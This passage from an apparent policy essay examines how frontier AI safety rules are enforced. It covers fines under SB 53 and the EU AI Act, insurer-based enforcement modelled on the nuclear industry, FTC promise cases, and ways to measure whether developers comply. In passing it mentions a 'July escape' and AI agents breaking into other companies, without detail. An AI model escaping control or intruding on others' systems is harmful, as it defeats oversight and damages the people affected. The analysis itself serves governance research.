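| An industry body's rule | The body | A fine or expulsion, if it has those powers |
| A safety framework that California's SB 53 requires | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
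| The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to withdraw the model |
| A treaty with inspections | The treaty body and other states | A finding of breach, then possibly loss of treaty rights or sanctions |

A developer that cared only about money would break a rule if the gain was greater than the probability of being punished multiplied by the total cost of the punishment, including lost reputation. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $30 billion could gain $200 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early. The maximum EU fine would be $900 million. Skipping the test would be profitable if the chance of paying that fine was one in ten, for an expected cost of $90 million, but not if it was one in three, for an expected cost of $300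 million.

A single maximum fine in California wouldn't deter this developer even if it was certain to pay. Deterrence would have to come from fines for repeated violations adding up, or from the embarrassment of a public case. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, which lowers *p*. A developer can lower it further by writing its framework vaguely.

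Loss of reputation could cost a company far more than $200 million or almost nothing, depending on whether customers find out, care and have an alternative. The cost of expulsion from an industry body is just as unpredictable, unless companies need membership to do business, as with FINRA.

An inspection raises the chance of detecting a breach but doesn't punish it, so other states then have to decide what to do. Treaties and domestic fines could therefore work well together, with international inspectors finding the breach and a national regulator imposing the fine. But a government that wants its developer to beat foreign rivals has little reason to fine it, so other states would need a penalty of their own.

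### Insurers, regulators and tribunals

Outside organizations can penalize companies for ignoring a voluntary rule. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate their plants. The institute can't fine anyone or close a plant, but the industry's mutual insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums, so a utility with a poorly run plant can pay more for insurance. Utilities also know that a federal regulator can shut their plants down, so the institute never had to rely on insurance alone.

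Frontier AI would be harder to insure because insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and there are few records of AI agents breaking into other companies. The nuclear utilities also shared an insurer and a reputation, since another meltdown anywhere would have threatened all of them. Frontier developers might see their reputations as shared after a serious accident, but now one company's failure can send customers to its rivals. A large developer that disliked an insurer's conditions could also cover its own losses.

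Regulators can also enforce a company's promises to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, although no general federal privacy law had required it to make them. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating it. A developer that published a safety framework and then ignored it could face a similar claim that it had deceived its customers. However, such cases could lead company lawyers to weaken future promises, for example by replacing "will" with "may consider".

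An international treaty or standard can help a country defend its own laws. The cigarette company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's tobacco controls before an international tribunal. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the World Health Organization's tobacco convention was of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence. The convention is a treaty, but it didn't bind Philip Morris, and the tribunal wasn't part of the convention's enforcement system. A small country defending a law on AI testing could use an international standard in the same way, much as WTO rules already allow for goods.

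### Watching the expensive decisions

To find out whether standards change what frontier developers do, researchers would need to know what developers did before they signed. Companies could give a safety institute a confidential record of their current tests and security measures before making a new pledge. Without that record, a company could present existing practices as new. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months later, partly to show whether they have changed anything.

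Researchers could also look for a change in the trend when a rule takes effect. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used this method on global cigarette consumption. For AI, researchers could measure how many days outsiders had with each model before release, extend the trend from before a law, and compare it with what happened afterwards. They could try this with New York's RAISE Act in January 2027 and the Illinois audits in 2028. But they would have only about a dozen developers to study, and an event like the July escape could change everyone's behaviour in the same month as a law.

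The most useful evidence would be a list of every model that crossed a threshold or failed a test. For each one, an embedded evaluator could record what the rule required, what the company did, and how much money it lost by delaying release. The list would have to include the models that companies released anyway, because omitting them would overstate compliance. If developers delayed release only where a regulator could fine them, that would be strong evidence for binding law. Voluntary standards would deserve more trust than their record so far justifies if developers also delayed release under their own policies while losing customers to a rival.

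The White House Accord faces its first test on 31 December 2026, the date by which its six signatories should have hired auditors. This is a rather weak test, because hiring an auditor is easy and all six will probably do it. A much better test would be how they respond the first time an auditor objects to a model that is ready to sell.
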